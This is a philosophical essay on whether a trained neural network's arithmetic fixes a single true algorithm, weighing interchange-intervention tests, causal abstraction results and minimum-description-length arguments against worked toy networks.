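Fresco and colleagues also look to the surroundings, but they don't expect them to remove the ambiguity. They discuss a neuron that helps locusts escape from approaching objects, in which two signals add together in one zone. Fabrizio Gabbiani and colleagues found evidence that the signals arrive there in roughly logarithmic form and that a later stage exponentiates their sum. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the original quantities, so the neuron as a whole multiplies. Fresco and colleagues say that the zone itself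 still both adds and multiplies, and that its neighbours use the multiplication. If the neighbours are computing too, the same question arises about them. In that case, we may at best be able to say that the zone computes one function given that its neighbours compute another.

Frances Egan rejects the problem. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, part of an exchange about her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), Oron Shagrir imagines one gate in two set-ups. In the first, an arm moves if either of two sensors is pressed, and we explain this by saying that the gate computes OR. In the second, the arm moves only if both are pressed, and we explain this by saying that the gate computes AND. Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the set-ups differ causally, because different voltages reach the gate. She thinks that once we have specified how the gate responds to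 every voltage, nothing about the computation is left for content to settle.

Monists should find Egan's answer the most attractive, because it treats the causal organisation as the only fact at issue and "AND" and "OR" as names that we may or may not find useful. But a monist who adopts it must accept that the one true description of the gate is the table of voltages, which does not include the logical function.

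### A network whose arithmetic is written down

Copeland and Shagrir's *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (2026) includes artificial intelligence among the fields these puzzles may affect. But an important difference between trained networks and rocks or locusts is that a file lists the network's weights and a program specifies every operation. A monist can therefore say that the computational graph is given and nobody has to read it into the hardware.

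Putnam's argument fails for a neural network because we know far more than the sequence of states it passes through in one run. We can run it on inputs it has never received, or overwrite one activation and compute the consequences. Its neurons are separate components that we can vary independently, as Chalmers requires. The chip's voltages need labels before they count as numbers, but engineers chose those labels when they designed the number format.

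Fresco and colleagues cite a remark by the philosopher Daniel Dennett that an artefact's designer settles what counts as an input and what counts as interference, whereas a brain has no designer to ask. The designers of a trained network chose its arithmetic, but they did not choose what the numbers inside it stand for, so its hidden neurons are more like the brain in this respect.

The three-neuron network, which adds the activations of its middle neurons A and B, shows what the arithmetic leaves open. If the inputs are only ever 0 or 1, there are four cases:

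| x₁ | x₂ | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If 1 means true, the output neuron computes "A or B", and the network detects whether its inputs differ. If 0 means true, the output neuron computes "A and B", and the network detects whether its inputs are the same. The two accounts have the same parts, connections and predictions. For example, on either reading, deleting B changes the output for inputs 0 and 1 from 1 to 0.

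A monist can treat this as relabelling, which the definition of monism allows. It goes further than reordering or rescaling the parts, since it changes which logical function we say a neuron computes. But it does not change the division into parts, and no experiment on the network could favour one account over the other.

The locust's ambiguity also arises in neural networks. Many classifiers, including language models, end by adding up a score for each possible answer and exponentiating each total. Since e²⁺³ = e² × e³, we can describe the same steps as adding scores or as multiplying probabilities (before they are scaled to sum to one).

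Grouping is more troublesome because activations usually take many values, and an interpreter has to decide which differences matter. Suppose a neuron computes s = x₁ + x₂, where the inputs are again 0 or 1, so s can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", and AND if we count only 2 as "on".

Here the monist can appeal to the rest of the graph. If the only neuron that uses s computes ReLU(s − 1), it outputs 0 when s is 0 or 1, and 1 when s is 2, so the network itself supports grouping 0 with 1, as AND does. This is Piccinini's idea of looking at the connections, and it works better for a network than for an arm because a network's connections are all written down.

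It does not always give a single answer, though. Consider a network that detects whether its inputs differ by computing

s − 2 · ReLU(s − 1)

This gives 0, 1 and 0 when s is 0, 1 and 2. One part of the formula uses the full value of s, and the other uses only whether s is 2. Neither AND nor OR captures everything s does here, and the best description is that the neuron counts. A monist can always adopt such a finer description and treat the coarser ones as simplifications. But this raises the problem that Shagrir pointed out. Two networks trained separately will almost never match in every numerical detail, so at the finest level we could not say that they had learned the same algorithm. To say that, we have to ignore some differences, and the graph does not determine how large a difference we may ignore.

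Chalmers's idle machine with its record of inputs also has a counterpart in neural networks. One way to detect whether two inputs differ is to work out "at least one is 1" and "both are 1", then check that the first is true and the second is false. The three-neuron network can't be doing this in its middle layer, because the algorithm must distinguish inputs of 0 and 0 from inputs of 1 and 1, and A and B are both 0 in either case. If we add two middle neurons that copy x₁ and x₂, and give them output weights of zero, each of the four inputs produces a different pattern in the middle layer. If we can group these patterns however we like, we can find "at least one" and "both" there, although the network's output depends on A and B exactly as before.

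We can exclude this spurious algorithm by requiring that its variables affect the network's output. Overwriting the copied values doesn't change the output, so the network is not running an algorithm that depends on them. Chalmers considered a requirement of this kind. Causal abstraction, a framework for testing proposed algorithms by intervening on a network, applies a version of it. The monist's case depends on such interventions and on how freely we may group activations when we interpret them.

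The philosophers' objections are therefore compatible with one form of monism, which holds that a trained network has a single causal structure, given by its arithmetic, and that accounts such as AND and OR are different labellings of that structure. They rule out the stronger claim that the arithmetic alone selects one higher-level algorithm, with definite logical functions and concepts. Shagrir would use what the network's states represent to determine the algorithm. He thinks facts about representation can be objective, but they may lie outside the network, so the same weights could run different algorithms in different surroundings. A monist who accepts his answer can still believe that each network in its setting has one correct algorithm, but not that the network's own computation fixes it.

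The surviving form is also less than most monists want, since the only division that the arithmetic supplies is the neuron-by-neuron one.

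## The argument from interventions

Two algorithms can give the same answer to every question and still differ in what would happen if someone changed an intermediate result along the way. Chalmers used this point against Putnam's rock. It also gives monists their most practical argument, because researchers can change a neural network's intermediate results whenever they like. In premises:

1. An algorithm implies predictions about what the output would be if its internal variables had different values.
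2. Different algorithms for the same task disagree on some of these predictions.
3. Researchers can change a network's internal states and check which predictions come true.

Therefore enough interventions will rule out every algorithm except one.

This wording is a reconstruction too, but Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) come close to it in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. They write that their method determines how the network "does, in fact, achieve its behavior", as opposed to telling a story about how it might. But they call an algorithm that passes all their tests "a faithful interpretation" of the network, where a monist would call it "the" faithful interpretation.

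The argument has a gap, because none of its three premises covers how to match an algorithm's variables, such as "both inputs are true", to a network's activations. A network has only activations, so anyone testing a prediction about a variable must first decide which activations correspond to it.

### One exchange of internal states

The usual test is the interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records an internal state. They then run it on another input, the base, but overwrite that state with the recorded value. They make the matching change in the algorithm and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same output.

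Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes AND, where 1 means true and 0 means false. It has two middle neurons, without a ReLU:

```
h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂
```

The network outputs true if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network always gives the right answer. The algorithm has two variables, V₁ and V₂, which copy x₁ and x₂, and it returns true if both are 1. The natural guess is that h₁ corresponds to V₁ and h₂ to V₂.

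Suppose the base input is (1, 1), the source input is (1, 0), and we exchange the first variable. In the algorithm, V₁ is 1 for both inputs, so the exchange changes nothing and the predicted output is "true". In the network, h₁ falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The sum is then 0.45 + 0.55 = 1, which is not greater than 1, so the output is "false". The prediction fails because h₁ depends slightly on x₂, while V₁ does not.

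Four bases and four sources make 16 pairs for each variable, or 32 in all. Six of the 32 exchanges fail, so the network scores 26/32, or 81.25%. This score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a single variable V and n possible inputs, the formula is

IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s [ H(b, s, V) = κ(N(b, s, Π(V))) ]

Here H(b, s, V) is the algorithm's output on base b when V takes its value from source s. N(b, s, Π(V)) is the network's output on b when Π(V), the neurons aligned with V, take their values from s. The function κ translates the network's output into the algorithm's terms, for instance by turning a number into "true" or "false". The square bracket equals 1 if the two sides agree and 0 if they don't. Large networks have too many possible pairs of inputs to test them all, so researchers test a random sample.

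A single training step on one of the failed exchanges raised the score to 100%. The step changed the weights slightly but left the answers to the four ordinary inputs the same. The test therefore distinguishes two networks that behave identically, and the monist's argument relies on tests that can do this.

If every exchange succeeds, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition with two maps. One map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and the other, ω, translates interventions. For every intervention i that ω covers,

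τ(Run(N with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it. In other words, the translation must commute with the interventions. This condition requires only that some suitable translation exists, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the same network and algorithm may have several.

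In the simplest translations, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons. Trained networks often spread a variable over many shared neurons, so researchers also re-express a layer's activations in new coordinates, exchange one of those coordinates, and convert the result back into activations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of the framework, defines these exchanges as distributed interchange interventions.

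Whether the AND network passes depends on which coordinates we use. We can solve its two equations for x₁ and x₂ and use the solutions as new coordinates. Exchanging the first coordinate then always produces the activations of some ordinary input. With the base (1, 1) and the source (1, 0), it produces those of (1, 1), and the network answers "true" as predicted. All 32 exchanges succeed with the original weights.

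### Two algorithms that pass every test

New coordinates can help us find an algorithm that was already there, but they can also make a rival algorithm fit the network. For example, a network can detect whether two inputs differ using the middle neurons s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and t = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Its output is s − 2t, and anything above 0.5 counts as "different".

| x₁ | x₂ | s | t | s − 2t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
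| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One algorithm for this task checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and answers "different" if at least one is but not both. We can read the result of the first check from s, where 1 or 2 means yes, and the second from t. Every possible exchange of s or t then gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

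A second algorithm directly computes whether the inputs differ. It also records whether both are 1, but does not use this record. We can find this algorithm in the network by rotating the layer's axes so that one new coordinate measures s − 2t and the other, at right angles, measures 2s + t (both up to a constant factor). The first coordinate gives the answer. The second is 0, 2 or 5, where 5 means that both inputs are 1. Every exchange succeeds here too, because the output depends only on the first coordinate.

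The two algorithms differ on whether the answer depends on "both", but an experiment that changes "both" confirms each algorithm under its own alignment. Suppose we run the network on 1 and 1 and replace "both" with its value for the inputs 0 and 0. In the first alignment, this changes the neurons from (2, 1) to (2, 0), and the output becomes 2, meaning "different", as the first algorithm predicts. In the second alignment, it changes the new coordinates from (0, 5) to (0, 0), which sets both neurons to zero, and the output stays at 0, as the second algorithm predicts.

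The two predictions come true because they are about different experiments. Changing only "both" means holding the rest fixed, and the rest is s under the first alignment but s − 2t under the second. The algorithms disagree, as the monist's second premise requires, but no single change to the activations tests them against each other.

### What exhaustive searches found

That network was built to illustrate the ambiguity, but Méloux and colleagues found the same ambiguity in networks they had trained. These networks were small enough for the researchers to enumerate every candidate explanation. One network was a multilayer perceptron (a network made only of successive layers of neurons) with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

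They first looked for circuits in the network that reproduce XOR by themselves, then asked what each one computes. They found 85 circuits with zero error. Each could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 valid ways on average, which gives more than 45,000 explanations of one very small network. They also started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network where it passes the interchange tests. Several algorithms aligned perfectly, and a single algorithm could align with several places. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which reviews these results, reports that the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

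These explanations are incompatible by Méloux and colleagues' definition, not just coarser and finer versions of one another. But some of the four kinds of ambiguity are more damaging to monism than others.

The circuits are the easiest of these results for a monist to explain. Suppose we give the original three-neuron network an exact copy of neuron A, and count any output above 0.5 as "different". Three circuits now detect differences without error: A with B, the copy with B, and all three neurons together. A monist can say that the one faithful description includes both A and its copy, and that a circuit is only a part of the network that would be sufficient alone, so a network can have several. The result refutes the claim that a network has only one circuit for a task, but a monist need not make that claim. The same defence may work when one algorithm appears in several places. Some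 of the 536 readings may also only relabel others, as when swapping true and false turns AND into OR. But these defences fail when different algorithms all pass the causal tests, because those tests were supposed to leave only one.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examines when equivalent circuits arise. Its experiments also use small multilayer perceptrons and Boolean tasks, with varied architectures and training methods. Methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on the size of the weights, were only weakly associated with uniqueness. Networks with larger hidden layers had significantly more equivalent circuits, and task complexity was also a strong predictor of their number. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to one causal pathway, with increasingly redundant circuits.

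That last finding fits the monist's distinction between spare parts and rival mechanisms, since a network can have many circuits but only one pathway. But the finding applies to simple tasks, and language models perform more complex ones. The effect of size also counts against the hope that larger networks will leave less room for alternatives.

Evidence from language models also suggests that explanations are not unique, though nobody can enumerate every explanation of such a model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports signs of non-uniqueness in models with up to 1.4 billion weights from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes circuits that perform the same task well but have very few connections in common. It also shows that in one explanation with only three connections, none of the three was individually indispensable. However,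 its criterion allows a circuit to perform slightly worse than the full model, so two circuits can both pass while each omits something that the network uses.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) has a narrower scope, but in pretrained models from three families it tests every subset of the neurons that a typical demonstration would report as responsible for an answer. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. If this holds more widely, a network might have a nearly unique circuit for some questions and several for others.

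### Any algorithm in any network

So far the translations have been rotations and other simple changes of coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allow any reversible translation in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task.

The three-neuron network, with the two extra middle neurons that copy x₁ and x₂ but don't affect the output, shows how this is possible. Interventions on the copies seemed to exclude the algorithm that works through "at least one" and "both", but we can make that algorithm pass by using a translation that works like a lookup table.

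Each of the four inputs produces a different pattern in the middle layer. The table can therefore list, for each pattern, whether at least one input is 1, whether both are, and a tag that identifies the input. Exchanges will create combinations that never occur naturally, such as "both" being true with the tag for inputs 0 and 1. Twelve of the sixteen possible combinations are new. For each new one, we choose activations that already make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. If that answer is "same", for example, we set A and B to zero. We also give the copies values that no input produces, such as 7 and 9, and use a different pair each time so that the table stays reversible.

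Next, we exchange "both", with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The algorithm's answer changes from "different" to "same", and so does the network's. The network's answer changes because using the table to convert the result back into activations changes B from 1 to 0, so what we called an intervention on "both" reaches the output through B.

The theorem extends this construction to networks with many layers. It makes five assumptions:

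- The possible inputs can be counted off one by one, as all finite strings of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, for every possible answer, some pattern of activations leads to that answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

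The second assumption makes it possible to look up in the table what the algorithm would compute, and the third provides patterns that give the required answers. There are always enough patterns because activations are real numbers, while the combinations to be placed are only countably many. The second assumption is false of the three-neuron network without its added copies, so the theorem does not apply to every network. But Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, this assumption almost surely holds for transformers with freshly randomised weights. The theorem covers exchanges whose values come from running actual inputs or from earlier exchanges of this kind, which are the exchanges researchers normally test.

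Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the result as a stronger version of the triviality arguments of Putnam and Searle. Chalmers had answered those arguments by requiring a system to have separate components that respond correctly to every change. If the translation is unrestricted, any algorithm can meet this kind of requirement.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable translation exists. Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of translation on exchanges to see whether a suitable one can be found in practice. The first used the neurons as they are, the second could rotate them, and the third, built from a reversible neural network, could also bend the space of activations.

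The first task was hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, and the answer is "true" if the first two match and the last two do too, or if neither pair matches. A small multilayer perceptron got almost every case right. One algorithm tested against the network compared each pair and then compared the results. With rotations, its score dropped sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the two comparisons are no longer available there. With the bending translation, the score was near perfect in every layer. A researcher's conclusion about where the network makes its comparisons would therefore depend on the translation.

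Sutter and colleagues then repeated the test on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The most complex translations still reached more than 80%. They also looked for an algorithm that identifies indirect objects in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the answer is Juana. The algorithm uses the order of the names to choose the answer. A nonlinear translation aligned it perfectly with untrained models of every size, and could also align it with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task.

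The theorem assumes that the network performs the task, so it doesn't cover these untrained models. Their perfect scores are a stronger objection to the causal argument than the theorem is. An algorithm cannot explain how a network solves a problem if the network doesn't solve it, so the translation itself must have learned to use the network's states to perform the task.

The one algorithm that failed was for hierarchical equality. It stores the first object before computing the answer, and it scored around 50% with all three kinds of translation. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small, because the layers do seem to preserve the first object. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that reversible networks could not learn the required interventions, but that is true only of this algorithm, and the networks learned the interventions for the others all too easily.

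### Which translations to allow

The most popular reply is to allow only linear translations, which include rotations. The experiments give it some support. In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, an eight-layer nonlinear translation scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task. Linear translations' scores rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear restriction, but they can't justify the intuition formally. They also note that linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so these too may learn part of the task.

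The restriction has a basis in the network itself. A layer usually begins by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, so it can read a linear combination of activations in one step but would need more computation to decode a non-linear code. This makes linear codes convenient, but networks don't have to use them. Csordás and colleagues found small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, that store each symbol as a vector whose direction encodes the symbol and whose size encodes its position in the sequence. No linear transformation of this code gives each position its own coordinates. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in a large pretrained language model where a causally relevant variable had a non-linear code, though most of the research they reviewed looked only for linear ones.

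In any case, linearity is not enough for monism. The two algorithms for detecting a difference both passed with nothing more than a rotation.

A stricter monist could forbid even rotations and insist on the neurons. There is a better case that this restriction comes from the network, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. It favours the algorithm that uses "at least one" and "both", since s and t are the neurons. But the output neuron receives only the combination s − 2t, which favours the algorithm that computes the difference directly. Both considerations are facts about the same six weights and two thresholds, and the network doesn't determine whether how the layer's activations arise matters more than what the next layer does with them.

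Restricting decompositions to neurons and groups of neurons can also leave no algorithm to find. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a search for the pairwise-comparison algorithm in a trained hierarchical equality network. No grouping of neurons matched the algorithm, but rotating the network's activations revealed it. Monism allows for networks with no faithful decomposition, so this result does not refute it. But this would be an odd defence of monism if it relied on the networks people want to understand having no higher-level algorithm.

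Another proposal is to test all of an algorithm's variables together. Geiger, Wu and colleagues exchange one variable at a time in their definition and let the rest of the algorithm run as usual. Someone could therefore locate each variable separately, in places that overlap, and assemble an algorithm that no single translation supports. Testing the variables jointly prevents this, and it is a reasonable requirement because an algorithm is a claim about how its variables work together. But it doesn't remove the rivals. Both algorithms for detecting a difference pass when we exchange their two variables at once, using a different source for each, and the theorem of Sutter and colleagues also covers exchanges of several variables.

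The problem may be what we count as an intervention. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a circuit that compares the first two of four objects but never uses the result. A separate component computes the hierarchical equality answer from all four objects in one step. Given enough freedom, we can translate this circuit into the algorithm that compares both pairs and then compares the results. But to set "the first pair matches" to true, we would have to replace the separate component's rule with one that compares only the last two objects. A natural objection is that this rebuilds the circuit, and that an intervention should only write a fixed value into a variable.

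In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) assume that someone has already sorted a representation's coordinates into blocks, one for each concept. They prove that the only recodings guaranteed to preserve every causal abstraction built on those blocks are those that recode each block internally and shuffle the coordinates. A recoding that mixes blocks will break at least one abstraction.

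Their example has two binary variables, X₁ and X₂. The recoding keeps X₂ under the name Y₂ and replaces X₁ with Y₁, which is 1 when X₁ and X₂ differ. Setting X₁ to 0 then means copying the current value of Y₂ into Y₁, rather than setting Y₁ to a fixed value. The requirement therefore rules out the recoding if we start from X₁ and X₂. If we start from Y₁ and Y₂, it rules out X₁ and X₂ instead, because setting Y₁ to 0 means copying X₂ into X₁. The theorem helps a monist who already has the right blocks, but monism is a claim about which blocks are right. For a neural network, the obvious starting point is the neurons, but choosing them brings back the restriction that ruled out rotations.

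Researchers also have to decide which values to write into the network. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions to evaluate. In one study in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. A monist could demand that a decomposition hold under both interventions, or even under the most damaging ones anyone can find, but would then have to explain why failure in a state that never occurs in normal use should count against the decomposition.

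### Explanations that carry over to new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard instead accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some translation, however strange, makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. Even a strange translation tells us, at least in principle, how to change the network to get any result the algorithm predicts, and this is what a causal explanation promises. They think that if we feel the circuit with the unused comparison doesn't really compare both pairs, we are noticing that the explanation is poor, not that it is false.

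On their account, an explanation is good mainly because it helps us predict behaviour we haven't yet observed. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can say whether the two judgements agree. If the child does this by comparing pairs, and can also tell up from down, then the child should be able to do the same task with arrows. An explanation that works only for the original shapes and faces doesn't account for everything the child can do.

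This criterion excludes some of the worst translations. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation for indirect objects on one set of names and tested it on names not used in training, the score was low. In work by Huang and colleagues that Geiger, Harding and Icard cite, variables located with linear translations helped predict how a model would perform on altered versions of a task. But the learned translations in Sutter and colleagues' main experiments also did well on examples held back from training, including some translations for networks with random weights. Testing on new examples of the same kind is therefore too weak, and somebody has to decide how different the new examples should be.

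For the network that detects a difference between two binary inputs, generalisation cannot distinguish between the two algorithms. The network has only four possible inputs, and both algorithms give the correct output for all of them. We could test other numbers, but we would have to define the task for those numbers, and the two algorithms as stated do not cover them.

Geiger, Harding and Icard make one claim that a monist could use. They expect an algorithm to generalise when the network encodes it in "vehicles native to how the system works", and whether a code is native sounds like a fact about the network. But they don't define the term, and they expect suitable restrictions to vary between kinds of system and between tasks. They also hold that good explanations depend on the goals, interests and background knowledge of the people who use them. On their account, we partly decide which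 tests matter, although the outcome of each test is objective.

Méloux and colleagues also consider giving up uniqueness, and suggest that for practical purposes it may be enough that an explanation lets us predict and control the network. An engineer who wants to correct a fault in the difference detector can use either algorithm, as long as they use the alignment that goes with it. A monist wants more than this, and so would a safety team that needs to know whether a network uses some piece of information at all. Whether the detector's output depends on both inputs being 1 seems to be a question of that type, and the answer differs between the two algorithms.

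The most promising fact for the monist may be that simpler translations began to succeed as the model learned. At the start of training, only complex ones aligned the indirect-object algorithm with the 410-million-weight model. The algorithm and the test stayed the same, so something about the network must have changed. This suggests ranking algorithms by how simple a translation they need, instead of drawing a line between permitted and forbidden translations.

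Researchers have already tried to weigh accuracy against complexity for probes, which are small models trained to read a property off a network's activations. They argued for years about how to do it, because a powerful enough probe can learn to compute the property itself. Sutter and colleagues think that the argument was never settled and that the same problem now applies to causal abstraction. If a simple translation scores 95% for one algorithm and a complex translation scores 100% for another, further interventions can't settle which algorithm to choose. To choose between them, a monist needs to measure error and complexity on a common scale.

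## The argument from the shortest description

Bits offer a common scale for error and complexity. The description length of a decomposition is the number of bits needed to state it and then use it to account for the data. A monist can propose that the faithful decomposition is the one with the smallest total. In premises:

1. Every decomposition that accounts for a network has a description length.
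2. One decomposition has a smaller description length than all the others.
3. A description can be short only by capturing structure that is really there, so the shortest one captures the network's real structure.

Therefore the shortest decomposition is the faithful one.

This reconstruction is close to a definition that Braun and colleagues adopt. They think it reasonable to define a network's mechanisms as a set of components that minimises the total description length of its behaviour, per data point, over its training data. The monist also has to show that the network works by the mechanisms this definition picks out.

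### Learning as compression

Jorma Rissanen developed the principle of minimum description length from 1978 to choose between statistical models. Grünwald introduces it in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* with three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly contains the whole sequence. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, so it can be compressed to roughly 7,200 bits.

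Rissanen's two-part code applies this idea to hypotheses. For data D, it selects the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data with its help. If the hypothesis gives the data a probability P(D|H), then L(D|H) is −log₂ P(D|H), so data with a probability of 1/8 take 3 bits. When we fit a curve to scattered points, a straight line takes few bits to state but leaves large errors to correct. A curve through every point leaves no errors but needs as many coefficients as there are points. The total, L(H) + L(D|H), is usually smallest for a curve between these two extremes.

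There is a good argument that compression reveals some kind of structure. There are far fewer short messages than long ones, so fewer than one in a thousand sequences can be shortened by more than ten bits. If a code chosen before seeing the data saves hundreds of bits, the saving is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

But this doesn't show that the shortest description matches the process that produced the data, and Rissanen would not have accepted premise 3. Grünwald reports his view that there are only models and data, and that a model is a language for expressing regularities, whether or not a "true" distribution exists. Grünwald adds that choosing short descriptions is a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. He still wants the method to find the true candidate, given enough data, in the idealised case where there is one. A monist who relies on that case assumes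 that a true decomposition exists and is among the candidates.

Preferring the shorter description also makes most sense when data are scarce. A curve forced through ten noisy points will probably miss the eleventh, and a simpler curve is likely to predict it better. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that a trained network is different, because we already have its complete description and there is no noise. The monist therefore needs some other reason to believe the shorter of two exact accounts.

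### Sparse autoencoders as codes

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the principle to sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the autoencoder's list of directions once and then, for each input, reports which directions are active and by how much. If the list has D directions, L₀ of them are active, and each amount takes B bits, the cost per input is at most about

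L₀ (B + log₂ D)

because it takes log₂ D bits to pick one item out of D.

For one autoencoder trained on GPT-2, an early language model, they assume that 65 of 25,000 directions are active for each token (a word or piece of a word) and that recording the strength of each active direction takes 7 bits. The description then takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 bits for sending the 768 activations directly. At the other extreme is a list with a separate direction for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one is active at a time. They calculate 13,993 bits for this list, but they multiply two terms that their formula adds, and the formula gives about 2,006. The ordinary autoencoder still gives the shortest description. They acknowledge that the comparison slightly favours it, because it captures only 93% of the variance in the activations and the alternatives are exact.

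Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and compared ones that had equal reconstruction error. When many directions were active at once, each looked like a small fragment of a digit, and when very few were active, each looked like a whole digit from the training set. The shortest description lay between these extremes, and its directions looked like pen strokes. Results like this make premise 3 attractive. However, they do not draw the monist's conclusion, and they say they cannot guarantee that an autoencoder's features are the true factors behind the data.

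Later work makes broader claims for compression. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) argues that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities, and *A Theory of Machine Understanding via the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2025) concludes that "to understand is to compress". Braun and colleagues use description length to decompose weights instead of activations. Gauderis and colleagues apply the two-part code to explanations in general. In their version, D is the network's behaviour, H is the explanation, and L(D|H) is the description length needed to correct the explanation's mistakes.

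### Ten parts or forty

Suppose two decompositions account for a network equally well. Decomposition A has 10 parts and uses two of them on each input, while decomposition B has 40 parts and uses one. Stating a part takes 100 bits, and we ignore the amounts for simplicity.

| | Decomposition A | Decomposition B |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | 10 | 40 |
| Parts used per input | 2 | 1 |
| Bits to state all the parts | 1,000 | 4,000 |
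| Bits per input to name the parts used | 2 × log₂ 10 ≈ 6.64 | log₂ 40 ≈ 5.32 |

B takes 3,000 more bits to state than A but saves about 1.32 bits on every input. At 2,269 inputs, A's total is still shorter by half a bit. From 2,270 inputs on, B's total is shorter, although nothing about the network has changed.

If 50 bits are enough to describe a part, the crossover halves to about 1,135 inputs. So with 2,000 inputs, the choice between A and B depends on how precisely we describe the parts.

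Counting parts instead of bits does not avoid this. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a network could in principle encode an entire corpus of text in a single weight. The precision is not entirely up to us, either. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that frequently used parts need more bits, because rounding errors in them do damage on more inputs. If the damage grows with the square of the error, a part used four times as often needs one extra bit for each of its numbers. But somebody has to choose the limit on total damage that the calculation starts from.

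The monist's obvious answer is to imagine unlimited data. The list of parts then takes up a negligible share of the description, and B gives the shortest description at any precision. Ayonrinde and colleagues ignore the length of the list for this reason, as do Bushnaq and colleagues when they group small pieces of weight matrices into larger parts.

Those bits also count against spurious parts, but they can be too few to exclude them. Olah's transcoder memorised a point that made up about 5% of its data. Suppose it has 100 correct parts, and a correct account of the point names three of them, which takes 3 × log₂ 100 ≈ 19.9 bits. If we add a memorised part to the list, we can name that part alone in log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits. This saves about 13 bits on 5% of the inputs, while the longer list adds only 0.014 bits each time we name any other part. With enough data, and only a few parts active on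 each input, the decomposition with the memorised part is shorter, even though the network has no such part.

Premise 3 is therefore false if accounting for a network means only reproducing its outputs. The monist has to exclude unfaithful candidates by other means, such as interventions, and then use description length to choose among the rest.

### Ties and the size of parts

If two decompositions tie for the shortest description, premise 2 fails. The identity matrix seems to be an example, since its axis pieces and its rotated pieces have descriptions of the same length.

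Description length handles this case well. Each piece is a rank-one matrix, which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Braun and colleagues calculate how many bits it takes to describe two such pieces that are always active together. With C parts on the list and α bits for each amount, the pieces take 2 log₂ C + 2α bits as separate parts but only log₂ C + 2α bits as a single part. Both ways of splitting the identity matrix therefore give a longer description than leaving it whole, which supports the monist's suggestion that the matrix is one part.

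Pieces that are usually but not always active together are harder. Merging them saves an index when both are active but wastes bits when only one is. Bushnaq and colleagues work out when to merge two rank-one parts that are used equally often. If there are k parts, and each of the two is active on a share q of the inputs that use the other, merging is cheaper when

α < q / (1 − q) × ½ log₂ k

With 1,024 parts and α = 5, we should merge two parts if they coincide more than half the time. Raising α to 20 raises that threshold to 80%. At the threshold, the merged and separate descriptions are equally long.

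Exact ties may be rare accidents, but α also controls how finely the method divides the whole network. Braun and colleagues note that everything merges into a single part when α is 0 and splits into rank-one pieces as α grows without limit. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and say that their grouping may not be the best one. A monist would have to find a value of α that the network itself determines.

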